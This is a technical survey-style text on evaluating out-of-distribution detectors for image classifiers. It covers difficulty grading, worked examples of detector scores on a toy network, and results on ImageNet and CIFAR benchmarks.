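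5. At each level, measure AUROC on the 50 test images per class against the ImageNet validation images.

Level 5 therefore contains classes of median difficulty for that classifier, and level 10 contains the thousand on which it is most confident.

Galil and colleagues ran this procedure on 525 public ImageNet classifiers, with MSP as the confidence. AUROC fell as the level rose, and at level 10 it was close to chance. A large vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, performed best at every level. These results date from 2023 and use a simple score, but even the best combination of network and detector in Rozumnyi and colleagues' 2026 test accepted most of the new images.

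One of the hardest classes is the viceroy butterfly, which looks much like the monarch, a known class, but has an extra black line across its hindwing. Each of the 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. Galil and colleagues keep such pairs by default because an expert can tell them apart, but their code lets users exclude them. Whether accepting a viceroy is a serious error depends on the application.

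Few classes are as consistently hard across classifiers as the viceroy. Galil and colleagues found that most new classes appear at every difficulty level, depending on the classifier. In the NINCO results, too, silverfish were easy for Mahalanobis distance to detect on one network and hard on another. A grade that depends only on the new class and the training class, such as WordNet distance, cannot capture these differences between networks.

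#### Whether the method is circular

The grade comes from the same score that the test evaluates, so AUROC has to fall from level to level, and the decline is not evidence that resemblance causes the failures. The procedure avoids one form of circularity by grading and testing on different images. If the grades reflected only noise in the 150 grading images, the decline would vanish on the 50 test images. Near-chance performance at level 10 therefore reflects a stable property of those classes for that classifier.

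Comparing two classifiers is more difficult, because level 10 contains different classes for each. Galil and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to ImageNet-O, whose images they consider biased against the ResNet-50 that selected them. If every classifier faces its own hardest classes, none is singled out. They also offer an argument for why the scores are comparable at the top level. Let $Z$ be the hardest group for classifier A and $K$ the hardest for classifier B, and suppose that A does better on $Z$ than B does on $K$. Since $Z$ is A's worst group, A does at least as well on $K$:

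$$\mathrm{AUROC}(A,K) \ge \mathrm{AUROC}(A,Z) > \mathrm{AUROC}(B,K)$$

So A beats B on the same set of classes, $K$. A symmetric argument applies to level 0, but there is no such guarantee for the levels in between.

The result shows only that A is better on the classes that are hardest for B. B may still be better on $Z$.

The argument also requires the group with the highest average confidence to have the lowest AUROC, which need not be the case. Suppose a classifier gives every image of one new class a confidence of 0.80, and 75% of known images score higher. The AUROC for this class is 75%. For another new class, it gives 0.99 to 60% of the images and 0.30 to the rest. If half the known images score above 0.99 and all of them above 0.30, the AUROC is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%. The second class is harder to detect, but it gets the lower severity because its average confidence is 0.71.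 Grading each class by its AUROC on the 150 grading images would avoid this error, apart from sampling error.

Results at each severity level can show differences that an average over all new classes hides. CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, can classify images by comparing them with class names. The best CLIP model had a higher mean AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other classifiers, but it was below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that similar class names, such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly", may be the reason.

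They also conclude that testing at a few levels is usually enough to choose a classifier, since the rankings at different levels are similar. Neighbouring levels do give similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.965 between levels 0 and 1, but the correlation between level 0 and the top level, 10, is only 0.376. A classifier that is expected to meet very similar new classes therefore needs to be tested at level 10 itself.

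### Grouping whole datasets by CLIP distances

A benchmark with many OOD datasets needs a grade for each dataset, and sorting them by hand invites arguments about what "near" means. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, calculate the grade from CLIP's embeddings, the vectors that it produces for images and texts. They scale all image embeddings to length one and compare each new dataset with the known one by four measures:

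- The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings:
$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$
- The Kernel Inception Distance also compares the two distributions, but through the similarities between pairs of images, without assuming that a mean and covariance describe each set.
- The centroid distance is the angle to the nearest average embedding of a known class.
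- The text distance is small if the images closely match a description of some known class.

K-means clustering then sorts the datasets into near, mid and far groups by their four scores. A dataset's group depends on the known classes. For example, house numbers are in the mid group for CIFAR classifiers but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. The best detector often differs from one group to another.

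Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked how much their results depend on the CLIP version, the set of measures and the clustering algorithm. Three versions of CLIP ordered the datasets similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for every measure except the text distance, which changed so much between versions that they never use it alone. When they left out any single measure, the new order still had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original. A different clustering algorithm produced identical groups in all 12 configurations.

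The number of groups is less certain. Three groups gave the best average silhouette score, which compares how close each dataset is to its own group and to the nearest other group. The score was 0.46 out of a maximum of 1, so the groups are distinct but not sharply separated. On ImageNet, two groups scored best.

The grouping is stable under these checks, but it may still be a poor measure of how close the classes are. The first two measures don't use class labels and compare all the images at once, so a different camera or resolution can increase the distance even if the objects are similar. The groups also depend on which datasets are in the collection, so adding a very distant one could shift the boundaries for the others. Finally, a single grade for a whole dataset hides differences between its classes. In NINCO, for example, the same detector almost always misses some classes and almost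 always catches others.

### Grading class and appearance separately

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also use CLIP in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but they grade individual images, giving each one a grade for semantic shift and another for covariate shift. They compare deciding when an image becomes OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. Since any boundary is arbitrary, they measure how far an image has shifted without deciding whether its class is new.

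To get two grades, they have to split CLIP's embedding into a part for the class and a part for the appearance. Large image collections rarely have labels for style, but it is easy to write two phrases that differ in only one respect, such as "a photo of corn" and "a sketch of corn". Long and colleagues therefore learn the split from text. They multiply the embedding by a matrix $W$ that rotates it without losing information, and treat the first half of the result as semantic and the second half as covariate. Training uses three phrases at a time: a starting phrase $t$, a phrase $t^{\text{class}}$ with a different class, and a phrase $t^{\text{style}}$ with a different style. For the semantic half, the loss is

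$$L_{\text{sem}} = \operatorname{dist}(t_{\text{sem}},\, t^{\text{style}}_{\text{sem}}) - \operatorname{dist}(t_{\text{sem}},\, t^{\text{class}}_{\text{sem}}) + \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. Minimizing it makes the semantic half change little with style and a lot with class. The loss for the covariate half does the reverse. Because CLIP places images and matching texts close together, the same matrix can then split image embeddings.

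Long and colleagues define the semantic grade of a test image as the distance from its semantic half to that of the tenth-closest ImageNet-1K image. They calculate the covariate grade the same way from the other half. Using the tenth-closest image rather than the closest reduces the effect of odd matches. They divide each grade into eight levels, which gives 64 combinations for 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images.

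The split works reasonably well. CLIP classifies 70.1% of ImageNet test images correctly with the full embedding, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. Random guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains some class information.

#### What detectors gain from a larger semantic shift

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 and report that most gained nearly 40 points of AUROC from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The table gives the average change in AUROC per level for five of the detectors. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images, GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the network, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features before scoring. The last two columns are for a second test set of generated images.

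| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

From level 1 to level 8, the semantic slopes add up to about 46 points for KNN, 39 for MSP and 25 for Mahalanobis distance. GradNorm and RankFeat hardly respond to the level on the real images. The grading method may partly explain KNN's larger total, because both the grade and KNN measure the distance to a near neighbour among known images, though they use different networks.

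On the real images, MSP, Mahalanobis distance and KNN lose 14 or 15 points over the full range of appearance, though Long and colleagues describe the effect as small. They suggest that an unusual appearance makes it harder for the network to extract the new class's features.

Semantic and covariate shifts tend to occur together in ImageNet-21K, so the dataset cannot separate them completely. The smallest covariate level contains 47% of the images at the smallest semantic level, but 0.1% of those at the largest. Some combinations of levels have too few images to test, so Long and colleagues generated a second set, with 5,000 images for each combination, by pairing ImageNet-21K class names with 51 styles. On these images, a stronger style change usually made detection easier, presumably because detectors flag a papercut or a constructivist poster for its style alone. For Mahalanobis distance,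 moving up one covariate level raised AUROC slightly more than moving up one semantic level. The generated images may also carry traces of the generator, which would help a detector flag them regardless of class.

The benchmark doesn't decide which images are new, so its smallest semantic level can include an "African bush elephant" that looks just like the known "African elephant", or an "athlete" wearing a T-shirt, which is a known class. Accepting such images is often correct, but it lowers the score at that level. The 40-point gain therefore combines better detection with a falling share of images that no detector should flag.

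Long and colleagues treat CLIP as a neutral measure and criticize severity levels for relying on a classifier that has never learned the new classes. This criticism is fair if the goal is to measure resemblance. But severity levels are meant to measure difficulty for one classifier, and that classifier's weaknesses are part of the difficulty. CLIP is also neutral only if the detector being tested doesn't use CLIP features.

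### Openness

Open-set researchers have long described the difficulty of a test by its openness, which depends only on the numbers of classes. With $K$ known classes and $N$ classes in the whole test, a common form is

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2K}{K+N}}$$

Openness is zero if the test has no new classes and rises as they are added. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 known classes, openness is 0.18 with 1,000 new classes and 0.59 with 10,000.

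Vaze and colleagues tried both numbers of new classes, chosen at random, and the larger number lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Replacing their Easy set with the Hard one, which has as many classes and therefore the same openness, lowered it by 5 to 6 points. Adding classes should have little effect because AUROC is an average over pairs of known and new images, and more classes from the same pool make this average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Openness may be useful for describing a test, but it doesn't predict which new classes a detector will miss.

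### Choosing a grade

To compare several classifiers or detectors, a tester needs a grade that doesn't depend on any of them and so tests them all on the same images at each level. Where classes have labelled attributes, as for birds, the best grade is how similar the new class's attributes are to those of the closest known class. Elsewhere, a practical substitute is the distance to the closest known images in an independent network's embeddings. Both grades should use the closest known class because a new class can be far from most known classes but almost identical to one of them.

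Severity levels suit someone who has already chosen a classifier and wants to find the new classes it handles worst. Calculating them requires sample images of plausible new classes, and the tester should recalculate them for every combination of network and score. For a shop that sorts almonds, for example, severity levels would identify wood pellets as a difficult class, even though an independent grade would probably place them far from the training classes.

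CLP can help explain why a detector missed a new class. If trained classifiers rarely confuse that class with the known ones, the images contain the difference, and better features might capture it. If the classifiers often confuse them too, the images may not show enough to tell the classes apart, and changing the detector is unlikely to help.

Grouping datasets by CLIP distance is enough to organize a large benchmark, provided that results for individual classes are also available. When the new images may also differ in style or image quality, grading class and appearance separately is worth the extra work, because with a single grade, flagging a difference in style would count as detecting a new class.

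## Computing the scores and seeing which new classes each one misses

A detector's score may react strongly to one kind of deviation from the training features and ignore another, so a new class's closeness to the known classes does not by itself determine whether the detector will catch it. These differences between scores are easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

### A network with three features

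Suppose a classifier has three known classes and three features. Its class means lie in a plane, at the tips of the star that neural collapse produces:

$$\mu_1=(1,\,0,\,0),\qquad \mu_2=(-0.5,\,0.866,\,0),\qquad \mu_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866,\,0)$$

The features of known images scatter around their class means with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each axis, and the global mean is the origin. The linear layer has no biases, and each weight vector is ten times its class mean, so an image whose features equal its class mean gets the logits 10, −5 and −5.

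Three new images will go through every score:

- The far image, at (0.1, 0, 0.8), points mostly out of the plane.
- The lookalike, at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), has nearly the same features as class 1.
- The in-between image, at (0.25, 0.433, 0), lies halfway between classes 1 and 2, as an animal might that has the shape of one known species and the markings of another.

### Distance to class means and to training images

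Mahalanobis distance takes three steps.

1. Compute the class means $\mu_c$ from the training images.
2. Subtract from each training feature vector its own class mean, and compute a single covariance matrix from all $N$ differences:
$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$
3. For a test image, compute the scaled squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:
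$$D^2(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction, which is 0.01 here. The far image's squared distance is (0.9² + 0.8²)/0.01 = 145. Known images have an average squared distance of 3, because each of the three axes contributes 1 on average, and 95% of them are below 7.8, so the detector flags the far image. It also flags the in-between image, whose squared distance is 75. The lookalike's squared distance is only 1.5, so it looks more familiar than the average image of class 1.

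The detector misses the lookalike because its offset from the class mean is no larger than the ordinary variation within the class. If known images varied by only 0.01 along the third axis, the lookalike's offset of 0.05 there would raise its squared distance to 26, and the detector would flag it. The scaling can therefore reveal a small difference in a direction where known images hardly vary. It can also give too much weight to directions unrelated to the class. Corrected versions such as the relative Mahalanobis distance address this problem.

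A single covariance matrix also assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same, roughly Gaussian shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on each class's features, and the features failed it. Their own score compares a test image with individual training images, so it needs no assumption about shape:

1. Divide every training feature vector by its length, and store the results.
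2. Divide the test image's feature vector by its length too.
3. Sort the stored vectors by distance from it. The score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest, $z_{(k)}$:
$$d_k(x)=\Big\|\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|}-z_{(k)}\Big\|$$

Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. In the three-feature network, distance to the direction of the nearest class mean can replace distance to the training images. This distance is 1.32 for the far image, 1.00 for the in-between image, and 0.13 on average for known images. It is 0.08 for the lookalike, which is in the middle of the training images of class 1.

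The score has the same weakness on real images. Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. With the usual 95% threshold, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 2.4% of house numbers and 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images. Mahalanobis distance on the same network accepted 1.5% and 45.5%.

### The residual and ViM

The residual measures only the part of a feature vector that falls outside the space the known classes occupy, so it doesn't depend on where the vector lies among those classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines the residual with the logits by treating "unknown" as one more class with its own logit.

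1. Move the origin of the feature space to $o=-(W^\top)^{+}b$, where the columns of $W$ are the weight vectors, $b$ holds the biases and $^{+}$ marks the pseudo-inverse. This absorbs the biases. From here on, $h$ is measured from the new origin.
2. Stack the training features as the rows of a matrix $X$, and find the $D$ eigenvectors of $X^\top X$ with the largest eigenvalues. These are the columns of a matrix $P$, and they span the principal subspace.
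3. Compute the residual, the length of what remains after projecting onto that subspace:
$$R(x)=\|h(x)-PP^\top h(x)\|$$
4. Compute a scaling constant from the training images, so that the residual and the maximum logit are equally large on average, and use it to obtain the virtual logit $z_0$:
$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i R(x_i)},\qquad z_0(x)=\alpha R(x)$$
5. Apply the softmax to all $C+1$ logits. The probability of the virtual class is the ViM score.

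Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones. Because only the order of the scores matters, ViM is equivalent to a simpler expression:

$$\alpha R(x)-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{z_k(x)}$$

The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits is another familiarity score, equal to the negative of the energy. This score is close to the maximum logit when one logit is much larger than the rest.

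In the example, the principal subspace is the plane of the class means. Known images have an average residual of 0.08 and an average maximum logit of 10, so $\alpha$ is about 125. The far image has a residual of 0.8, which gives it a virtual logit of 100 and a ViM score of 99 in the simpler form. Known images average 0. The lookalike scores 6.3 − 9.0 = −2.7, and the in-between image, which has no residual, scores 0 − 3.2 = −3.2. Both therefore score as more familiar than the average known image. The in-between image's low logits, 2.5 for each of its two classes, raise its score relative to that average, but its zero residual lowers it by more.

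Wang and colleagues report that ViM helps less on datasets whose images have small residuals. On BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, texture photographs had an average residual of 8.16, while iNaturalist's species photographs had 4.65, the smallest of the four test sets. Scoring images by the residual alone gave an AUROC of 97.7% on textures but 76.8% on iNaturalist. ViM raised the iNaturalist figure to 89.3%, which was still lower than that of two detectors that don't use the residual. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling species apart requires class-specific information, which the residual discards. They add that ViM cannot be better than the features it uses.

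Kim and Yoon's much newer detector found iNaturalist easy, so a test set can have small residuals without being hard for other scores.

### NECO's share of the norm

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use the same kind of subspace but measure an angle. They run a principal component analysis on the training features, project the test image's features onto the first $d$ components, and divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole vector:

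$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|P^\top h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}$$

A share near 1 counts as familiar. If both methods use the same origin and subspace, the share equals $\sqrt{1-R^2/\|h\|^2}$, so it contains the same information as the residual divided by the vector's length. The far image has a share of 0.1/0.806 = 0.12, the lookalike has 0.998, and the in-between image has exactly 1. Known images average 0.995, so NECO in this form also misses the lookalike and the in-between image.

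Ben Ammar and colleagues justify the score by proposing a fifth property of neural collapse, in which the average feature vector of the new images becomes perpendicular to every known class mean during training. They measured this for CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the new images, and the deviation from a right angle was low for both.

An average can be perpendicular to the class means even if no individual image is. Suppose one lookalike lies near each of the three known classes, at 0.9 times the class mean plus 0.05 along the third axis. The in-plane parts cancel, so the average is (0, 0, 0.05), which is perpendicular to all three class means. Yet each lookalike has a share of 0.998. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the average, and add a hypothesis to extend it to individual images. *BootOOD* (2025) criticizes NECO and related methods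 for relying on a strong assumption that known and new inputs differ in angle.

For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the share by the maximum logit. The in-between image now scores 2.5, well below the average of about 10 for known images, but the lookalike still scores 9.0. The logit also contributes much of NECO's performance on real networks. Averaged over five test sets, adding it raised the AUROC from 71.9% to 78.9% on a ResNet-50 and from 91.5% to 94.1% on a ViT-B.

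The results on near and far classes differ as the example predicts. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 new | CIFAR-10 network, house numbers new | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 new | CIFAR-100 network, house numbers new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 85.1% | 92.1% | 75.4% | 77.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.2% | 90.4% | 55.9% | 80.0% |
| Residual | 76.1% | 90.2% | 46.0% | 72.5% |
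| ViM | 85.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% | 86.1% |
| NECO | 86.6% | 95.9% | 70.3% | 88.6% |

On the CIFAR-100 network, NECO beats MSP by 11 points on house numbers and loses to it by 5 on CIFAR-10. The residual is below chance on CIFAR-10, so those images fit the principal subspace slightly better than the CIFAR-100 test images do.

CIFAR-100 lacks some of CIFAR-10's classes, such as cats, dogs and ships, so Ben Ammar and colleagues are wrong to explain the weak result by saying that it includes them all. But it has close relatives of many CIFAR-10 classes, such as wolves and leopards, so resemblance remains a plausible cause.

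The NECO figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the number of components $d$ that worked best on each test set. On ImageNet with a ViT-B, it was 140 for ImageNet-O and 490 for iNaturalist. Someone who doesn't know the new classes in advance can't tune $d$ this way. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance in the training features, and they found that performance changes little once $d$ is above a certain value.

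### Alignment with the weights, and feature norm

If training images gather at their class means, and the weight vectors line up with those means, then each training image's features, measured from the global mean, must point along the weight vector of its class. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, derive this from the first and third properties of neural collapse and turn it into a detector called NCI. For the predicted class $c$, the first part of the score is

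$$\text{pScore}(x)=\cos\big(w_c,\;h(x)-\mu_G\big)\,\|w_c\|$$

Computing pScore doesn't require storing training features or inverting a covariance matrix, so it takes about as long as computing MSP. The score measures an angle rather than a distance because the collapse is incomplete in ordinary networks, which makes it hard to estimate how far along the weight vector an image should lie. The angle is enough to detect the in-between image, which is 60° from both of its classes and has a pScore of 5.0, compared with an average of 9.9 for known images. The lookalike scores 9.97, above that average, so pScore misses it.

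The second part is the feature norm. The class means can only form a wide star if they are far enough from the origin, and training gives the features of new images no such push outwards. Liu and Qin therefore expect new images to have shorter feature vectors, and add the sum of the absolute feature values to the score:

$$\text{NCI}(x)=\text{pScore}(x)+\alpha\|h(x)\|_1$$

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to ViM's. Liu and Qin choose it from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 by testing on images of random noise, so they don't need examples of real new classes.

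The norm is a weaker signal than the other scores in the example. The norm, measured as ordinary length, is 0.50 for the in-between image, 0.90 for the lookalike and 0.81 for the far image. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images would be about 0.85. The detector barely flags the far image, and would accept that image if the image's component outside the plane were a little larger.

On real networks, new images do not reliably have shorter feature vectors. *COSTARR* notes that published findings conflict and that the pattern can differ between classes. PostMax, an earlier open-set detector, relies on new images having *longer* vectors and divides the maximum logit by the feature norm. In *COSTARR*'s tests on NINCO, PostMax did better than the maximum logit on four of five networks and almost the same on the fifth. The gain may come from the angle rather than from new images having longer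 vectors, because when biases are small, dividing a logit by the feature norm leaves roughly $\|w_c\|\cos(w_c,h)$, which is nearly the same as pScore.

### What each score accepts

The table below gives the results for the three-feature network. The third column shows the range that contains 95% of known images, so a detector accepts any image inside it.

| Score | Average known image | Accepted range | Far | Lookalike | In-between |
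| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 3 | up to 7.8 | 145 | 1.5 | 75 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.13 | up to 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Residual | 0.08 | up to 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| ViM, simpler form | 0 | up to 15 | 99 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| NECO's share | 0.995 | from 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Share × maximum logit | 9.95 | from 8.3 | 0.12 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
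| pScore | 9.9 | from 9.7 | 1.2 | 9.97 | 5.0 |
| Feature norm | 1.01 | from 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Every score accepts the lookalike, so combining them would not help. If a new class activates one known class's features to the usual degree, a detector cannot tell the two apart by position. The in-between image's position does differ from those of the known classes, but only some scores detect the difference. The residual, ViM and NECO's plain share miss it because a mixture of two known classes stays inside the subspace that the known classes span. The distances and pScore catch it because they compare the image with individual classes.

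Real new classes scatter as known ones do, which makes these results less extreme. If the images of a new class spread around the lookalike's position with the usual standard deviation of 0.1, Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of about 64% and an FPR95 of about 85%. For a class that spreads around the in-between position, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance would be almost 100%. The residual would get 50%, because the new class scatters out of the plane exactly as much as the known ones. NECO's share would get about 70%, because the same scatter makes a larger angle when the vector is half as long. ViM would get about 75%, because the logits are lower.

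### The scores on ImageNet

Liu and Qin tested these scores on one ResNet-50 in 2023. The table gives AUROC for the two near test sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and for two far ones.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 72.1% | 80.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.9% | 55.4% | 61.8% | 79.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 97.1% |
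| ViM | 65.5% | 78.6% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| NECO | 74.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| pScore alone | 66.8% | 80.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Feature norm alone | 68.8% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 88.2% |
| NCI | 73.9% | 83.5% | 97.0% | 96.6% |

ViM scores almost 16 points higher than MSP on textures but more than a point lower on NINCO. A close-up of a woven or cracked surface apparently produces features that no known class has, whereas most NINCO images show ordinary objects and animals, whose features overlap with those of the known classes. The nearest-neighbour score shows the same pattern. Contamination makes all the scores look worse than they are on SSB-hard, but it doesn't affect NINCO.

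NECO and NCI are the only scores in the table that beat MSP on both near sets, by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Both use more than geometry or direction. NECO multiplies by the maximum logit, and NCI adds the norm, which improves its result on SSB-hard by seven points. Liu and Qin also added the norm to a nearest-neighbour score, which improved it by less than two points on SSB-hard and about six on iNaturalist. On their CIFAR-10 network, the norm made no difference to NCI, which got 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and 90.8% on house numbers.

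Mahalanobis distance is below chance on SSB-hard here, but this result is specific to the network. On a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Ben Ammar and colleagues measured it at 93.9% on NINCO and 85.7% on SSB-hard, against 89.0% and 80.3% for MSP. The network can matter more than the choice of score. Newer scores have not closed the gap. On SSB-hard, Kim and Yoon's 2026 detector did about as well on average as NCI did on the ResNet-50.

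### The familiarity hypothesis

The example assumes that a near class activates the features of a known class and little else. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer gave a general reason to expect this, which they call the familiarity hypothesis. They argue that detectors based on the maximum logit mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network learns features that help separate the known classes. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of them, so all its logits are low.

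In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a fixed level, while images of the other four classes activated about six. Having fewer active features explains why images of new classes often have shorter feature vectors.

Their main experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its surroundings:

1. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, birds and boats, and kept seven others, such as cats and buses, as new classes.
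2. In each known image, they replaced the object with a heavily blurred copy and recorded how much each feature changed. A feature that weakened was evidence of the object's presence, and one that strengthened was evidence of its absence.
3. They split these features again by whether their weight for the class was positive or negative.
4. For each new image, they calculated how much each of the four groups lowered the logit, compared with an average known image.

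In the new image with the lowest maximum logit, the loss of positively weighted presence features lowered the logit by 6.2. Negatively weighted absence features lowered it by another 1.1, and the other two groups together by less than 0.2. Across all 857 new images, the positively weighted presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the new images that looked most familiar, these features were even more active than in an average known image, which is why none of the scores detects the lookalike in the example.

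The most useful of the hypothesis's three predictions is that training on additional classes should improve detection, because the network learns more features whose absence can signal a new class. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes and ten new ones, training on the remaining 80 classes as well raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. This fits the hypothesis, but richer features would also help a detector that responds to the presence of something new. Mahalanobis distance reached only 58.8% on the same network, so the extra features alone were not enough for it to detect the new classes well.

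Another prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. This supports the prediction only weakly, since any detector should do worse when the object is blurred.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, because the logit uses only the features relevant to each class. It did on all five of their test problems, and on SSB-hard it scored 73.2% to Mahalanobis distance's 51.5%. The result does not generalize. Wang and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance had a higher average AUROC than the maximum logit on all six of their ImageNet networks, although their test sets included textures and ImageNet-O, which favour Mahalanobis distance. On the ViT-B that Ben Ammar and colleagues tested, Mahalanobis distance scored one point higher than the maximum logit on NINCO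 and one and a half points lower on SSB-hard.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for when a network mistakes a new class for a very similar known one with high confidence. The hypothesis predicts a related failure when an image contains a known object beside a new one, as with the flying fox and the oranges. The known object supplies all the familiar features, so the maximum logit stays high.

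### Features that the logits ignore

The familiarity hypothesis is about the logits, and some geometric scores can detect unfamiliar features as well as the absence of familiar ones. A fourth image in the three-feature network, at (1, 0, 0.8), has everything that class 1 normally has, plus a strong unfamiliar component. Its maximum logit is 10 and its norm is 1.28, so detectors that use either score accept it. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 64 and its residual is 0.8, so detectors that use either of those flag it. They can do this only if the network has a feature that responds to the unfamiliar part.

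*COSTARR* argues that such features are common and that the linear layer suppresses them. Most of a class's weights are near zero, so a feature that matters for other classes can be strongly active in a new image without affecting the predicted class's logit. For one ImageNet class, the logit averaged 8.96 on images of the class and 8.14 on the new images from NINCO that the network most confidently mistook for it.

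The proposed score compares both versions of the features with those of the predicted class $m$. It joins the raw features $h$ to the weighted ones, $h\odot w_m$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. It then takes the cosine between this longer vector and its average over training images of the class, $\hat\mu_m$, and multiplies the result by the maximum logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written $\lambda$:

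$$S(x)=\lambda(x)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\cos\big([\,h,\;h\odot w_m\,],\;\hat\mu_m\big)\Big)$$

For the same ImageNet class, this score averaged 0.65 on known images and 0.37 on the new ones, separating them much more clearly than the logits did. *COSTARR* also tested the score on all of NINCO with five networks, using a measure that counts a known image as a success only if the network accepts it and classifies it correctly. On a ResNet-50, the score reached 0.699, compared with 0.625 for the maximum logit and 0.664 for MSP. On Hiera-H, a large transformer, it reached 0.812, compared with 0.706 for the maximum logit and 0.760 for MSP.

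The raw features account for most of this improvement. Comparing them with the class averages, without the weighted features or the logit, gave 0.681 on the ResNet-50 and 0.809 on Hiera-H. The logits therefore discard information that helps detect new classes, including some near ones. It is less clear that this information consists of unfamiliar features, because the cosine to a class average falls when either an unexpected feature is active or a familiar one is missing. *COSTARR*'s experiments do not separate these two cases.

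## How training removes differences the detector would need

In *COSTARR*'s tests, the features held useful information that was missing from the logits. But training can also remove information from the features themselves, and no score computed from those features can recover it.

### A dog classifier and a breed it never sees

Suppose a classifier learns to distinguish beagles, poodles and Dalmatians. Beagles have smooth three-coloured coats, poodles have curls and Dalmatians have spots. The English foxhound, which is absent from training, has a coat much like a beagle's but is taller, with longer legs. A person would tell the two apart by their build. The classifier can lose that difference in five steps.

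1. Early in training, the features respond to both coat and leg length. Leg length varies among beagles too, with age, pose and camera angle.
2. The network finds that the coat alone identifies every breed. Knowing the leg length as well hardly improves its predictions.
3. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. Its gradient with respect to the features is
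$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k-w_y)$$
This gradient lies entirely in the directions along which the classes' weight vectors differ. Three classes have at most two such directions. Along them, the least confidently classified beagles get the largest push, so they catch up with the typical ones and the class tightens.
4. If leg length lies outside those two directions, the loss does nothing to preserve it. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, then gradually weakens the parts of the network that compute it. If leg length overlaps with the two directions, the loss works against it, because a long-legged beagle should get the same label as a short-legged one.
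5. A foxhound now activates the coat features as a beagle does, and its long legs barely move it. Its features end up close to the beagle mean.

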